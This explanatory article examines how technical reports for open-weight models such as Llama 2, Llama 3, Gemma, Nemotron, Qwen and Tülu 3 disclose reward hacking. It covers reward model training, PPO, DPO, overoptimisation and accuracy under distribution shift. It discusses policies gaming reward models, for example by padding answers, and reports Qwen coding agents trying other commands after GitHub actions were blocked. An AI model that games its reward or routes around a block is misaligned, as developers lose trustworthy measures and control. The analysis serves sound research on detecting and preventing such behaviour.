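# What open-weight model reports disclose about reward hacking

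## How a language model is trained against a reward model, and how it can exploit it

An open-weight language model is a model whose weights, the billions of numbers set during training, anyone can download. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Google DeepMind's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its Tülu models together with their training data and code. Most of these releases come with a technical report on how the developer trained the model. Part of that training consists of raising a score, which often comes from a second neural network, the reward model, that estimates how good a person would find a response. The estimate has flaws, and the language model can earn a higher score by exploiting them without doing what the score was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

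### From supervised fine-tuning to preference pairs

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta stopped at 27,540 such examples. The team had found that the model's own answers were often as good as the ones annotators wrote by hand, so it moved the annotators' effort to comparing answers.

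Each comparison yields a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with one marked as better. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model, picked the better one, and recorded on a four-step scale how much better it was. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million of these comparisons. A language model can also grade or compare responses, and is then called an LLM judge. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) had four models answer each prompt and used GPT-4o to rate every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and a randomly drawn answer with a lower average became the rejected one.

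### The reward model and its loss

No team of annotators could keep up with the responses that a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. In Llama 2 it is a copy of the language model with a new final layer: where the original predicts the next token, the copy outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the rejected one. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

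−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r_chosen and r_rejected are the two scores, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response.

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the probability σ(1.0) is about 0.73 and the loss, −log 0.73, is about 0.31. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69, and swapped scores would give 0.27 and 1.31. Training therefore changes the reward model's weights most for the pairs it ranks wrongly.

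The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0, so a score on its own does not measure how good a response is. The loss also covers only the responses that appear in the pairs. The reward model will score other kinds of responses too, but those scores are extrapolations that training has not checked.

Developers vary the formula a little. Touvron and colleagues subtract a margin inside the brackets when the annotator had a strong preference. With a margin of 1.0, for example, the pair above would have a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, and training would push its scores further apart. Meta's Llama Team dropped the margin in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) because it saw smaller improvements from the margin as the data grew.

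### Optimising the policy

Once the developer has a reward model, they can use its scores in several ways to train the language model, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy learns from scores on its own attempts. In each iteration, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A separate network, the value model, estimates the expected score. PPO then makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more probable and those of worse-than-expected responses less probable, with a clipping rule that limits how much one update can change the policy. The updated policy generates the next batch. Meta ran Llama 2 through 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 scored responses. Over that many attempts, the policy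 can arrive at kinds of response that no annotator compared.

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in nats. The developer chooses a coefficient β and subtracts β times the divergence between the policy and the reference from the reward. For a single response, the deduction is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. If the policy has become 100 times as likely as the reference to write a response, the logarithm is 4.6. At β = 0.1 the deduction is 0.46, which reduces a score of 2.0 to 1.54.

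Rejection sampling is simpler. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, and the policy trains on it as if a person had written it. The Llama Team typically drew between 10 and 30 responses per prompt. These all come from one fixed version of the policy, whereas PPO keeps sampling from the latest version. Touvron and colleagues point out that this difference shrinks once a developer repeats the procedure over many rounds, as Meta did. Researchers also study best-of-n sampling, which selects a response in the same way but doesn't train the policy on it.

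Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs and doesn't query a reward model during training. Its loss has the same form as the pairwise loss above, but replaces each score with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of the response and the reference model's. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 at β = 0.1. Much of DPO's appeal is that it needs less compute. In a comparison by Lambert and colleagues, DPO took about 4 hours on one computing node, while PPO took roughly 28 hours on two and had slightly lower average scores.

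After training, developers evaluate the new model by running benchmarks with known answers and asking people or LLM judges to compare it with rivals. They also choose among checkpoints, the versions saved during training. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, developers then repeated the process with new preference pairs, completing six rounds in all for Llama 3. Evaluation can also reveal reward hacking. The reward curve rises in the same way whether the responses are improving or only their scores are, so developers need a measure that the training did not optimise to tell the two apart.

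### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Padding is a simple example of how a policy can exploit a reward model. Annotators tend to prefer thorough answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model trained on their choices may give extra credit for length. If it does, training makes the policy pad its answers more often, because padding raises the score even when it doesn't help the reader. This can happen without the policy intending to cheat.

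*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the difference between two functions, the true objective that developers care about and the reward used in training. It defines reward hacking as optimisation that shifts the policy towards responses that maximise the training reward but make the true objective worse. This is stricter than everyday usage in the field, which would also count padding that leaves the quality of an answer unchanged.

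Wang and colleagues extend the argument to verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem. Such a program is hard to fool with a wrong answer that sounds convincing, but if it checks only the final answer, it gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation.

Overoptimisation, a related idea, means training past the point where a rising reward still brings better responses. A policy can hack the reward before overoptimisation begins. Early in training, for example, it may already pad its answers while also learning to follow instructions, so that its responses improve on balance.

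The standard measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI. Tracking true quality throughout optimisation would have required too many human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its scores the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies.

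The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose with it at first, flattened, and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient). The curve is an upside-down parabola. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 for illustration: the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, a divergence of about 6 nats, and by 25 nats the whole gain has gone. Under PPO the formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more preference data raised the gold reward that a policy could reach.

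Ordinary noise would produce some shortfall between proxy and gold scores. If the proxy equals the true reward plus random error, then picking the highest-scoring responses partly selects for errors that raise the score. When quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of the gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward. But in this simple model, the true reward still rises whenever the proxy does. Gao and colleagues saw it fall while the proxy rose, so this kind of noise cannot fully explain their result.

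They found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so the same number of nats in a technical report can reflect very different amounts of optimisation. They also found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward attainable at a given divergence. The penalty acted much like stopping the training early, although they cautioned that this finding could depend on their settings.

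The gold reward was itself a model's output, so the study shows only that a policy's score from one reward model can fall while its score from another rises. It doesn't show where the peak would be if people judged the outputs of Llama or Gemma. The general pattern does seem to hold for newer models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the divergence a preference dataset can safely support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under their upper bound, ten times as much data allows at most 2.3 more nats. They also cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall under DPO, so leaving out the reward model does not remove the problem.

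### What a technical report discloses

The team that builds a model writes its technical report, the developer decides what goes in, and nothing obliges the team to report failed runs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* (2024), for instance, mentions training the policy with "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm" but doesn't name or describe the algorithm. Lambert and colleagues are unusual in setting out to publish negative results as well as successes. When a report doesn't mention reward hacking, the team may have seen none, may not have looked for it, or may have looked and not published the result.

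What reports do contain falls into four grades of disclosure, which are easy to confuse:

- Observed exploitation with figures: Lambert and colleagues plot average benchmark scores that drop as the policy moves away from its starting point.
- Observed exploitation described in words: when the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, its coding agents tried to get round the block with other commands, according to the account of the Qwen3-Coder-Next report that Rogero (2026) gives in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*.
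- Stated precaution: Touvron and colleagues call the KL penalty useful for training stability and "to reduce reward hacking".
- A measure taken for another reason, which readers may link to reward hacking: the Gemma Team averages several trained models in *Gemma 2* (2024), and the purpose it gives is better overall performance.

Only observed exploitation is evidence that reward hacking took place. A stated precaution shows that a team thought reward hacking was possible, or knew that others had run into it. A measure taken for another reason doesn't show even that, though it might be a sensible defence. The grade applies to each passage, not the whole report. *Llama 2*, for example, describes several precautions and also records that the team had not yet seen its reward and human preferences diverge.

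Five reports supply the main cases. They differ in where the reward came from and in how the policy learned from it.

| Model | Report | Date | Source of the reward | Optimisation of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Touvron and colleagues | July 2023 | Two reward models, for helpfulness and safety, trained on preference pairs | Rejection sampling, with PPO added in the last round |
| Gemma | *Gemma* | March 2024 | Reward model trained on human preference pairs | Unnamed reinforcement learning algorithm |
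| Llama 3 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | July 2024 | Reward model trained on human preferences, used to select responses | Rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning, then DPO |
| Gemma 2 | *Gemma 2* | August 2024 | Reward model about ten times the size of the policy | Algorithm similar to that of Gemma 1.1 |
| Tülu 3 | Lambert and colleagues | November 2024 | Preference pairs from an LLM judge, then verifiable rewards | DPO, then PPO |

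## How reward model accuracy is measured, and why it falls on newer samples

As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score responses unlike the ones it learned from, and it may judge them less well. Researchers call this change in the responses a distribution shift. Touvron and colleagues gave it as a reason for collecting new comparisons every week, writing that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless its training covers the new responses.

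The sentence relies on a citation, although it reads like a result from training Llama 2. Meta published no curve showing an old reward model's accuracy on newer responses, so readers can't tell how far or how quickly accuracy fell.

### The paper behind Meta's claim

The cited paper, *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020), covers a different kind of training, that of generative adversarial networks. In these, one network (the generator) writes text and a second (the discriminator) estimates the probability that a person wrote it. The generator is trained to raise that estimate. A discriminator therefore works much like a reward model, except that it estimates only whether text looks human and never compares the quality of two responses. Thomas Scialom later helped lead the Llama 2 project.

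In the experiment, one generator wrote summaries at several temperatures. At temperature 0, the generator always picks the most probable next token, and at temperature 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities. A discriminator trained on temperature-0 summaries gave other temperature-0 summaries an average probability of 0.17 of being human-written, compared with 0.79 for human summaries. It gave the same generator's temperature-1 summaries an average of 0.84, higher than for the human summaries. A discriminator trained on temperature-1 summaries had the opposite problem, averaging 0.23 for temperature-1 summaries and 0.76 for temperature-0 summaries. Training on a mixture of temperatures mostly fixed this, though the average for human summaries fell to 0.69.

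Scialom and colleagues also tested summaries from an earlier checkpoint of the generator, saved one epoch (one pass through the training data) before the final one. The temperature-0 discriminator's average rose from 0.17 to 0.26, and the temperature-1 discriminator's from 0.23 to 0.31, a much smaller loss than changing the temperature caused. This test used older text than the discriminators had trained on, while Meta was worried about newer text. The remedy also differs, since Scialom and colleagues replaced 1% of the discriminator's training examples with samples from previous steps so that it would not forget them. Their paper is good evidence that a learned judge can specialise in one narrow kind of output and fail on others, but it doesn't measure how well a reward model trained on human preferences judges outputs from an improving policy.

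A second paper by the same group comes closer, although Meta cites it for the fine-tuning step in rejection sampling instead. In *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) used a discriminator to steer a summariser without changing the summariser's weights. At each step, the discriminator rescored the most likely continuations. They tested one version with a fixed discriminator and another that retrained it on the summaries it had helped select.

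ROUGE-1 measures how many of the words in a human reference summary reappear in the machine's summary. On news articles, the summariser scored 42.98 without a discriminator, 42.90 with the fixed one and 44.05 with the retrained one. On social media posts, which it had not trained on, the scores were 18.76, 18.19 and 19.76. Steering with the fixed discriminator therefore made the scores slightly worse, while retraining the discriminator improved them.

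In preliminary tests, giving the discriminator a weight of 1 raised BLEU-1, another word-overlap score, but a weight of 5 lowered it below the 27.70 scored without a discriminator. With the fixed discriminator, the score was 28.38 at a weight of 1 and 24.26 at a weight of 5. Retraining the discriminator made the drop smaller, from 29.25 to 27.47. Gao and colleagues later measured a similar rise and fall with reward models. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, as Scialom and colleagues acknowledge, and the training used no human preferences. Still, the tests directly compare a fixed discriminator with a retrained one, and *Llama 2* reports no similar comparison for its reward models.

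### Accuracy on held-out pairs

A reward model's accuracy usually means the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response the annotator preferred. Random guessing would get 50%. Meta set aside 1,000 pairs from each batch of comparisons and pooled them into one test set for helpfulness and one for safety. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 63.2% of the helpfulness pairs, and the final safety reward model agreed on 64.5% of the safety pairs. GPT-4, prompted to choose the better answer, agreed on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs. A public reward model from the Open Assistant project agreed on 53.8% and 53.4%.

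These figures look low for models that guided all of Llama 2's preference training. Part of the reason is that annotators disagree. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators would prefer response A to response B. A reward model that scores A higher matches a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time, and no reward model can do better on pairs like this one.

Touvron and colleagues also broke accuracy down by how strongly the annotator preferred the better response. The table's first two columns of figures give the final models' results. The other three come from an ablation, an experiment that removes or varies one component, here the margin in the helpfulness reward model's loss.

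| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Safety model on safety pairs (%) | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs (%) | Ablation: no margin (%) | Ablation: small margin (%) | Ablation: large margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 76.3 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 65.7 | 60.9 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
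| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3 | 54.7 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | 64.5 | 63.2 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

Accuracy falls steeply as the preference gets weaker. The safety model judged 94.3% of the clearest pairs correctly, but only 55.3% of the closest ones. At least a third of the helpfulness pairs must have had one of the two weakest ratings, because the helpfulness average could not otherwise be as low as 63.2%, given the accuracies in the table. The same calculation gives more than half for the safety pairs.

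The small margin ran from 1 for "significantly better" through 2/3 and 1/3 to 0 for the weakest rating, and the large margin from 3 through 2 and 1 to 0. Either margin improved average accuracy by about half a point. The large one helped most on the clearest pairs (79.1% to 80.7%) and slightly lowered accuracy on the closest (54.5% to 54.3%). Both also pushed the scores towards two separate clusters, one high and one low. Touvron and colleagues warned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to a change like that. Accuracy doesn't reflect the change because it depends only on which score in a pair is higher.

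Touvron and colleagues argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy. This is reasonable, because confusing two nearly equal answers does the user little harm. But the responses that a policy writes to one prompt late in training may well be close in quality, and rejection sampling and PPO both depend on telling such responses apart. When quality barely differs, an irrelevant feature such as length can determine which response scores higher, and a reward model that is right 54.7% of the time does little to prevent this.

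### Pairs that become harder to rank

The breakdown by rating matters for the claim about degradation because the mix of ratings changed as Llama 2 improved. Touvron and colleagues plotted each rating's share by batch and found that pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" became much more common, while pairs rated "significantly better" became rarer. They attribute this to better models more often producing two equally good responses.

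This alone can lower a reward model's accuracy. Take the final helpfulness model's four accuracies from the table and apply them to two invented batches:

| Rating | Accuracy (%) | Share of an early batch, invented (%) | Share of a late batch, invented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 30 | 10 |
| Better | 67.5 | 30 | 25 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 25 | 35 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7 | 15 | 30 |
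| Average accuracy | | 67.9 | 62.7 |

The average accuracy drops by 5.2 points only because the late batch has more close pairs. The reward model is as accurate as before on each kind of pair, no response is unfamiliar to it, and the policy has not exploited anything.

A falling accuracy curve could therefore come from unfamiliar responses, from pairs closer in quality, or from both. To separate these causes, a developer could freeze one reward model, score it on each later batch, and report accuracy separately for each annotator rating. If accuracy within each rating stayed level while the average fell, the growing share of close pairs would explain the fall. If accuracy also fell on pairs that annotators found easy, the unfamiliar responses would be contributing. Meta's 1,000 held-out pairs per batch would have been enough for a rough version of this test, because the standard error of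 an accuracy near 63% would be about 1.5 percentage points, and a fall of five points would probably have shown up.

The published test sets pool the batches, which hides any such trend. If every batch contributed the same number of pairs, the first batch, with 5,561 comparisons, had the same weight as the last, with 249,356. Meta also plotted accuracy against the amount of training data, and it rose week by week for all sizes of reward model, without levelling off. But because the later reward models had trained on more data, the curves can't separate the benefit of a larger dataset from the benefit of a more recent one. They also don't show how accurate an old reward model is on new batches.

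Meta had also asked its annotators to begin with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. The reward scores of sampled responses declined over the batches, which Touvron and colleagues took as a sign that the newer prompts were harder. The average response grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. Annotators may also have become stricter with experience about what counted as "slightly better". Even a breakdown by rating would not fully separate the effects of these changes.

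*Llama 2* also shows how much reward model accuracy depends on the test pairs. Its helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness pairs, compared with 72.0% on Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, 75.5% on OpenAI's summarisation comparisons and 80.0% on a Stanford dataset. The model scored lowest on Meta's pairs even though they most resembled its training data, which also included some public pairs. Meta's pairs came from variants of one improving chat model, so the responses in each pair were presumably harder to tell apart. Comparing accuracy figures from different test sets can therefore be misleading.

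### Reward models on translated and scrambled text

One way to isolate unfamiliarity is to change how the responses look while keeping the pairs the same. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, did this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They tested a public OpenAssistant reward model on pairs of English summaries that people had compared, similar to those it had trained on. Then they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. They kept the human labels from the English originals, so the share of near-ties stayed the same.

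| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and translating the prompts lowered it by only 2.0. The 6.6-point fall is close to the 5.2 points in the invented example above, where no response was unfamiliar, so the size of a fall is weak evidence of its cause. The translation software may have caused some of the fall by making good summaries worse or making two summaries harder to tell apart.

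Calibration error measures the gap between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. A well-calibrated reward model is right on 80% of the choices it makes with 80% confidence. The average gap rose from 14.5 to 20.0 points when the responses were translated.

LeVine and colleagues then varied the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words, with a rising probability of altering each word. For small shifts in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. For large shifts, confidence also dropped, and calibration recovered until it was better than on the original text. The translated responses behaved like a small shift, with around a 15% chance of altering each word.

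A policy that gradually moves away from its starting point would produce small shifts first, and the range where the reward model is overconfident is the worrying one. But the comparison with training is limited, because LeVine and colleagues do not claim that scrambled words represent any real distribution shift, and neither scrambling nor translation is aimed at a high score. Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates, so it could do more damage than a random shift of the same size.

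They also tested a way of detecting unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone. Their measure, the energy score, is

S = −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two responses, and a high S suggests text unlike the training data. When they picked one pair with translated responses and one original pair at random, the translated pair had the higher S about 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. As a warning of reward hacking, though, the measure has an awkward property. S goes *down* when the rewards go up. A policy that had found a way to inflate its scores would make its responses look more familiar by this measure.

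### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

Developers care about reward model accuracy mainly because they expect a more accurate reward model to train a better policy. Touvron and colleagues wrote that, with everything else equal, an improvement in the reward model "can be directly translated into an improvement" in the chat model. They made this claim while discussing curves of reward model accuracy against data and model size. Neither those curves nor their finding that reward scores rose with human quality ratings tests the claim. A test would require training several policies that differed only in their reward model.

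Nvidia used accuracy to choose between two ways of labeling preference data for its Nemotron-4 340B model. More than 98% of the model's alignment data was synthetic, so the company needed an automatic way to decide which of two responses was better. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), it first showed each pair to an LLM judge in both orders and kept only the pairs where the judge gave the same answer both times. It later tried the Nemotron-4 reward model and compared the two methods on the public benchmark from *RewardBench* (2024), which contains pairs with known preferences and on which guessing scores 50%. On chat pairs that are hard to tell apart, the reward model scored 87% and the LLM judge scored 54%, so Nvidia switched to the reward model for its later datasets.

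The gap is large, but it doesn't show that reward models beat LLM judges in general. Nvidia doesn't name the judge where it gives this comparison. Elsewhere in the report, it lists accuracies on the same category for several other language models, from 60.3% for Claude 3 Opus to 80.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, all above the judge's 54%. Nvidia also reports no second policy trained on the judge's choices, so the comparison doesn't show how much switching to the reward model helped.

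Alibaba's Qwen team was more sceptical about such benchmarks. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) compared Qwen's reward model with three others on RewardBench, RMB, PPE and an internal set of Chinese preferences. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. PPE, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), has one part based on human preferences and another based on tasks with checkable answers. That paper also compared PPE scores with human ratings of models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

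| Reward model | RewardBench | RMB | PPE, human preference | PPE, checkable tasks | Chinese preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 59.8 | 59.3 | 60.6 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 94.1 | 64.6 | 64.3 | 63.6 | 60.0 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88.3 | 74.0 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-RM-72B | 91.6 | 68.7 | 64.8 | 69.9 | 61.3 |

The benchmarks' rankings hardly agree. Athene-RM-70B came last on RewardBench and first on RMB. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model came second on RewardBench and last on all the others, and it did no better than chance on the Chinese pairs. The Qwen team suggested that tuning a reward model too heavily for one benchmark may make it worse on others. That is plausible, but benchmarks that cover different skills and languages would produce different rankings even without such tuning.

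The Qwen team then made a stronger claim, which it called more important. It said its repeated experiments had shown that current reward model benchmarks "do not accurately predict" how well a policy will perform after training with a given reward model. The next sentence says only that a higher benchmark score does not *necessarily* go with a better policy. The table contains only benchmark scores, and the team didn't publish the training runs behind its conclusion, so readers can't check either version. A reward model could produce a worse policy than its benchmark score suggests because the policy exploited it, but there are more ordinary explanations, and the team doesn't say which applied.

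*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes the kind of experiments that the Qwen report lacks. It introduces a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues also tested whether the new scores predicted how well the reward models worked in best-of-n sampling and PPO.

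Benchmark scores largely predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-n sampling. A Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters, taken straight after supervised fine-tuning, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven test suites covering maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its selections was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

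The results with PPO were different. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 starting model against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Weak reward models produced weaker policies, so the benchmark was useful for ruling those out. But among reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, higher accuracy made almost no difference, and all of them led to policies about as good as the DPO version.

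When Malik and colleagues used reward models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct to train the Tülu policy, several with top benchmark scores failed to improve it, even though both model lines descend from the same Llama 3.1 base. Results also dropped when a reward model had trained on a different collection of prompts from the one used in PPO. Changing the KL penalty's coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not eliminate the difference in results between the model lines. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well but PPO results poorly. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a successful reward model to their own model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

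Meta's claim remains reasonable if we take "everything else being equal" seriously, but the PPO results count against the idea that each further point of accuracy improves the policy. Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of its own chat model so that they would have the same knowledge. Touvron and colleagues warned that a reward model without that knowledge might favour hallucinations, or confident false statements. The Qwen team used the same prompts for its reward model and its reinforcement learning, and sampled responses at different temperatures from Qwen checkpoints at different stages of training. It said it varied the temperature for diversity and did not describe this as a precaution against reward hacking, but the choice fits the findings of both *ColdGANs* and *RewardBench 2*.

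One reason for the weak link is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite 2025 work by Razin and others, which found that training is affected by both a reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores over a policy's responses. If all of the responses get nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even when the ranking is right. The Qwen team applied this by training first on the prompts whose responses had the most widely spread scores.

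Spread in scores can also be harmful when the reward model separates answers that are equally good. *RewardBench 2* has a category for this, with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones. Otherwise, training may push the policy harder towards the highest-scoring colour than towards being correct. An ordinary test on preference pairs would miss this because every pair must have a winner.

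Accuracy can also miss rare flaws that training would exploit. Suppose that one response in 100 contains a phrase that makes the reward model score it far too highly. Only about 2% of random pairs include such a response, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most two percentage points. But if a developer draws 30 responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 26% chance that it contains the phrase. PPO would make the phrase more common with every update.

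In that case, reward hacking would cause accuracy to fall on newer samples. Annotators would see the phrase in many responses and begin marking them down, while the reward model kept scoring them highly. The errors would then show up on pairs that people find easy, so near-ties couldn't explain them. PPO comparisons like the one in *RewardBench 2* might not catch this, because the paper reports the best checkpoint from each run. A policy that peaked early and then deteriorated would look as good in those results as one that held steady.

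## Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model each round

If a reward model inaccurately scores responses unlike those it was trained on, a developer can collect labels on the new responses and retrain it. Meta did this throughout the development of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Nvidia repeatedly updated the models that generated its training data, but it does not describe retraining its reward model. This difference could matter a good deal for reward hacking, because the longer a reward model stays the same, the more chances a policy has to exploit its flaws.

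### Llama 2's weekly batches

Each week, Meta's annotators delivered a new batch of comparisons of responses from the latest chat models. As the data grew, Meta trained new reward models. It then trained the next policy by rejection sampling from the most recent one, using the best reward model it had at the time. Repeating this produced five versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

Meta collected labels in 14 batches, nearly three for every new version. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as the company took on more annotators and they became more efficient, and the total reached 1,418,091. Meta kept the old batches, but the last four contained 55% of all the comparisons and the first five less than 10%.

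After training each new version, Meta sampled from both it and its predecessor in the next annotation round. Touvron and colleagues did this to check for regressions at no extra cost, and they added that it could make the responses more diverse. Meta trained each new version from the base model, not from the previous version's weights, so bad behavior could pass from one version to the next only through answers the older version had generated.

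Touvron and colleagues did not see the reward diverge from human preferences, and they suggested that repeatedly updating the reward model might be helping to prevent it. They report no test of this hypothesis, which would have required training a second policy against an old reward model and asking people to judge the results.

### Public preference data as a precaution

Before Meta had enough labels of its own, it trained its reward models on public datasets. These held about 1.5 million comparisons, more than a million of them from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Meta could have dropped the public data later because, as Touvron and colleagues point out, the reward model only had to learn preferences about Llama 2's outputs.

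Meta saw no harm from the public data in its experiments, and kept it because it thought the data might help the reward model generalise and "prevent reward hacking". In the final mixture, the helpfulness reward model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of Meta's safety data and the public data. The safety reward model trained mainly on Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's public harmlessness data, with 10% helpfulness data. Meta found that this 10% improved accuracy when both responses in a pair were safe.

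Outside data might help if, for example, the better answers in Meta's pairs contain more bulleted lists. A reward model trained only on those pairs may treat lists as a sign of quality, and the policy can then earn a higher score by adding them everywhere. If lists don't go with better answers on Stack Exchange, the public pairs weaken the association. But public data has its own quirks, and Meta didn't train one policy with the public data and another without it, so nobody outside Meta can tell how well the stated precaution worked.

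### The regression in RLHF-V3

Up to RLHF-V3, Meta trained each policy only on answers from the version before it, so V3 learned only from V2's answers. The models kept improving overall but lost some abilities. By reading outputs, Meta found that V3 was worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines in poems. It then began including the best answers from all earlier versions. Meta says this brought considerable improvements and dealt with the problem, but gives no figures.

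Meta treats the episode as forgetting, in which a network loses an ability after training on data that no longer exercises it. The episode would count as reward hacking only if the reward model had scored the worse poems higher, so that training pushed the policy towards them. Meta could have checked this by scoring V2's and V3's poems with the same reward model, but it published no such scores.

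The remedy gives some support to the forgetting explanation. Meta changed which answers the policy learned from but still chose them for their high reward model scores. If the reward model had scored unrhymed poems higher, older rhyming poems would probably not have been selected, and adding them to the pool would have done little.

### Llama 3's six rounds

For Llama 3, Meta's Llama Team went through the cycle six times. After each round, annotators compared pairs of responses, each pair from two different models. The team drew these from several models trained on different data mixes and with different recipes. The team also made the prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved, to target the areas where the model lagged.

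The reward model was trained on all the preference data available at the time, whereas DPO used mainly the latest batches. The team favored recent pairs for DPO because they better matched the responses of the policy it was training. This makes sense, because DPO changes the probability of the particular responses in a pair, and a policy gains little from learning to avoid responses it no longer produces. Old pairs can still be useful for training a reward model, because it has to score whatever responses it receives.

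The team also discarded near-ties, training both the reward model and DPO only on pairs that annotators had rated "significantly better" or "better" and leaving out the two weaker ratings. Llama 2's reward model had been right on only 54.7% of the closest helpfulness pairs, so there may have been little to learn from them. But under the new rule, the reward model was no longer trained on close comparisons, which it has to make during rejection sampling.

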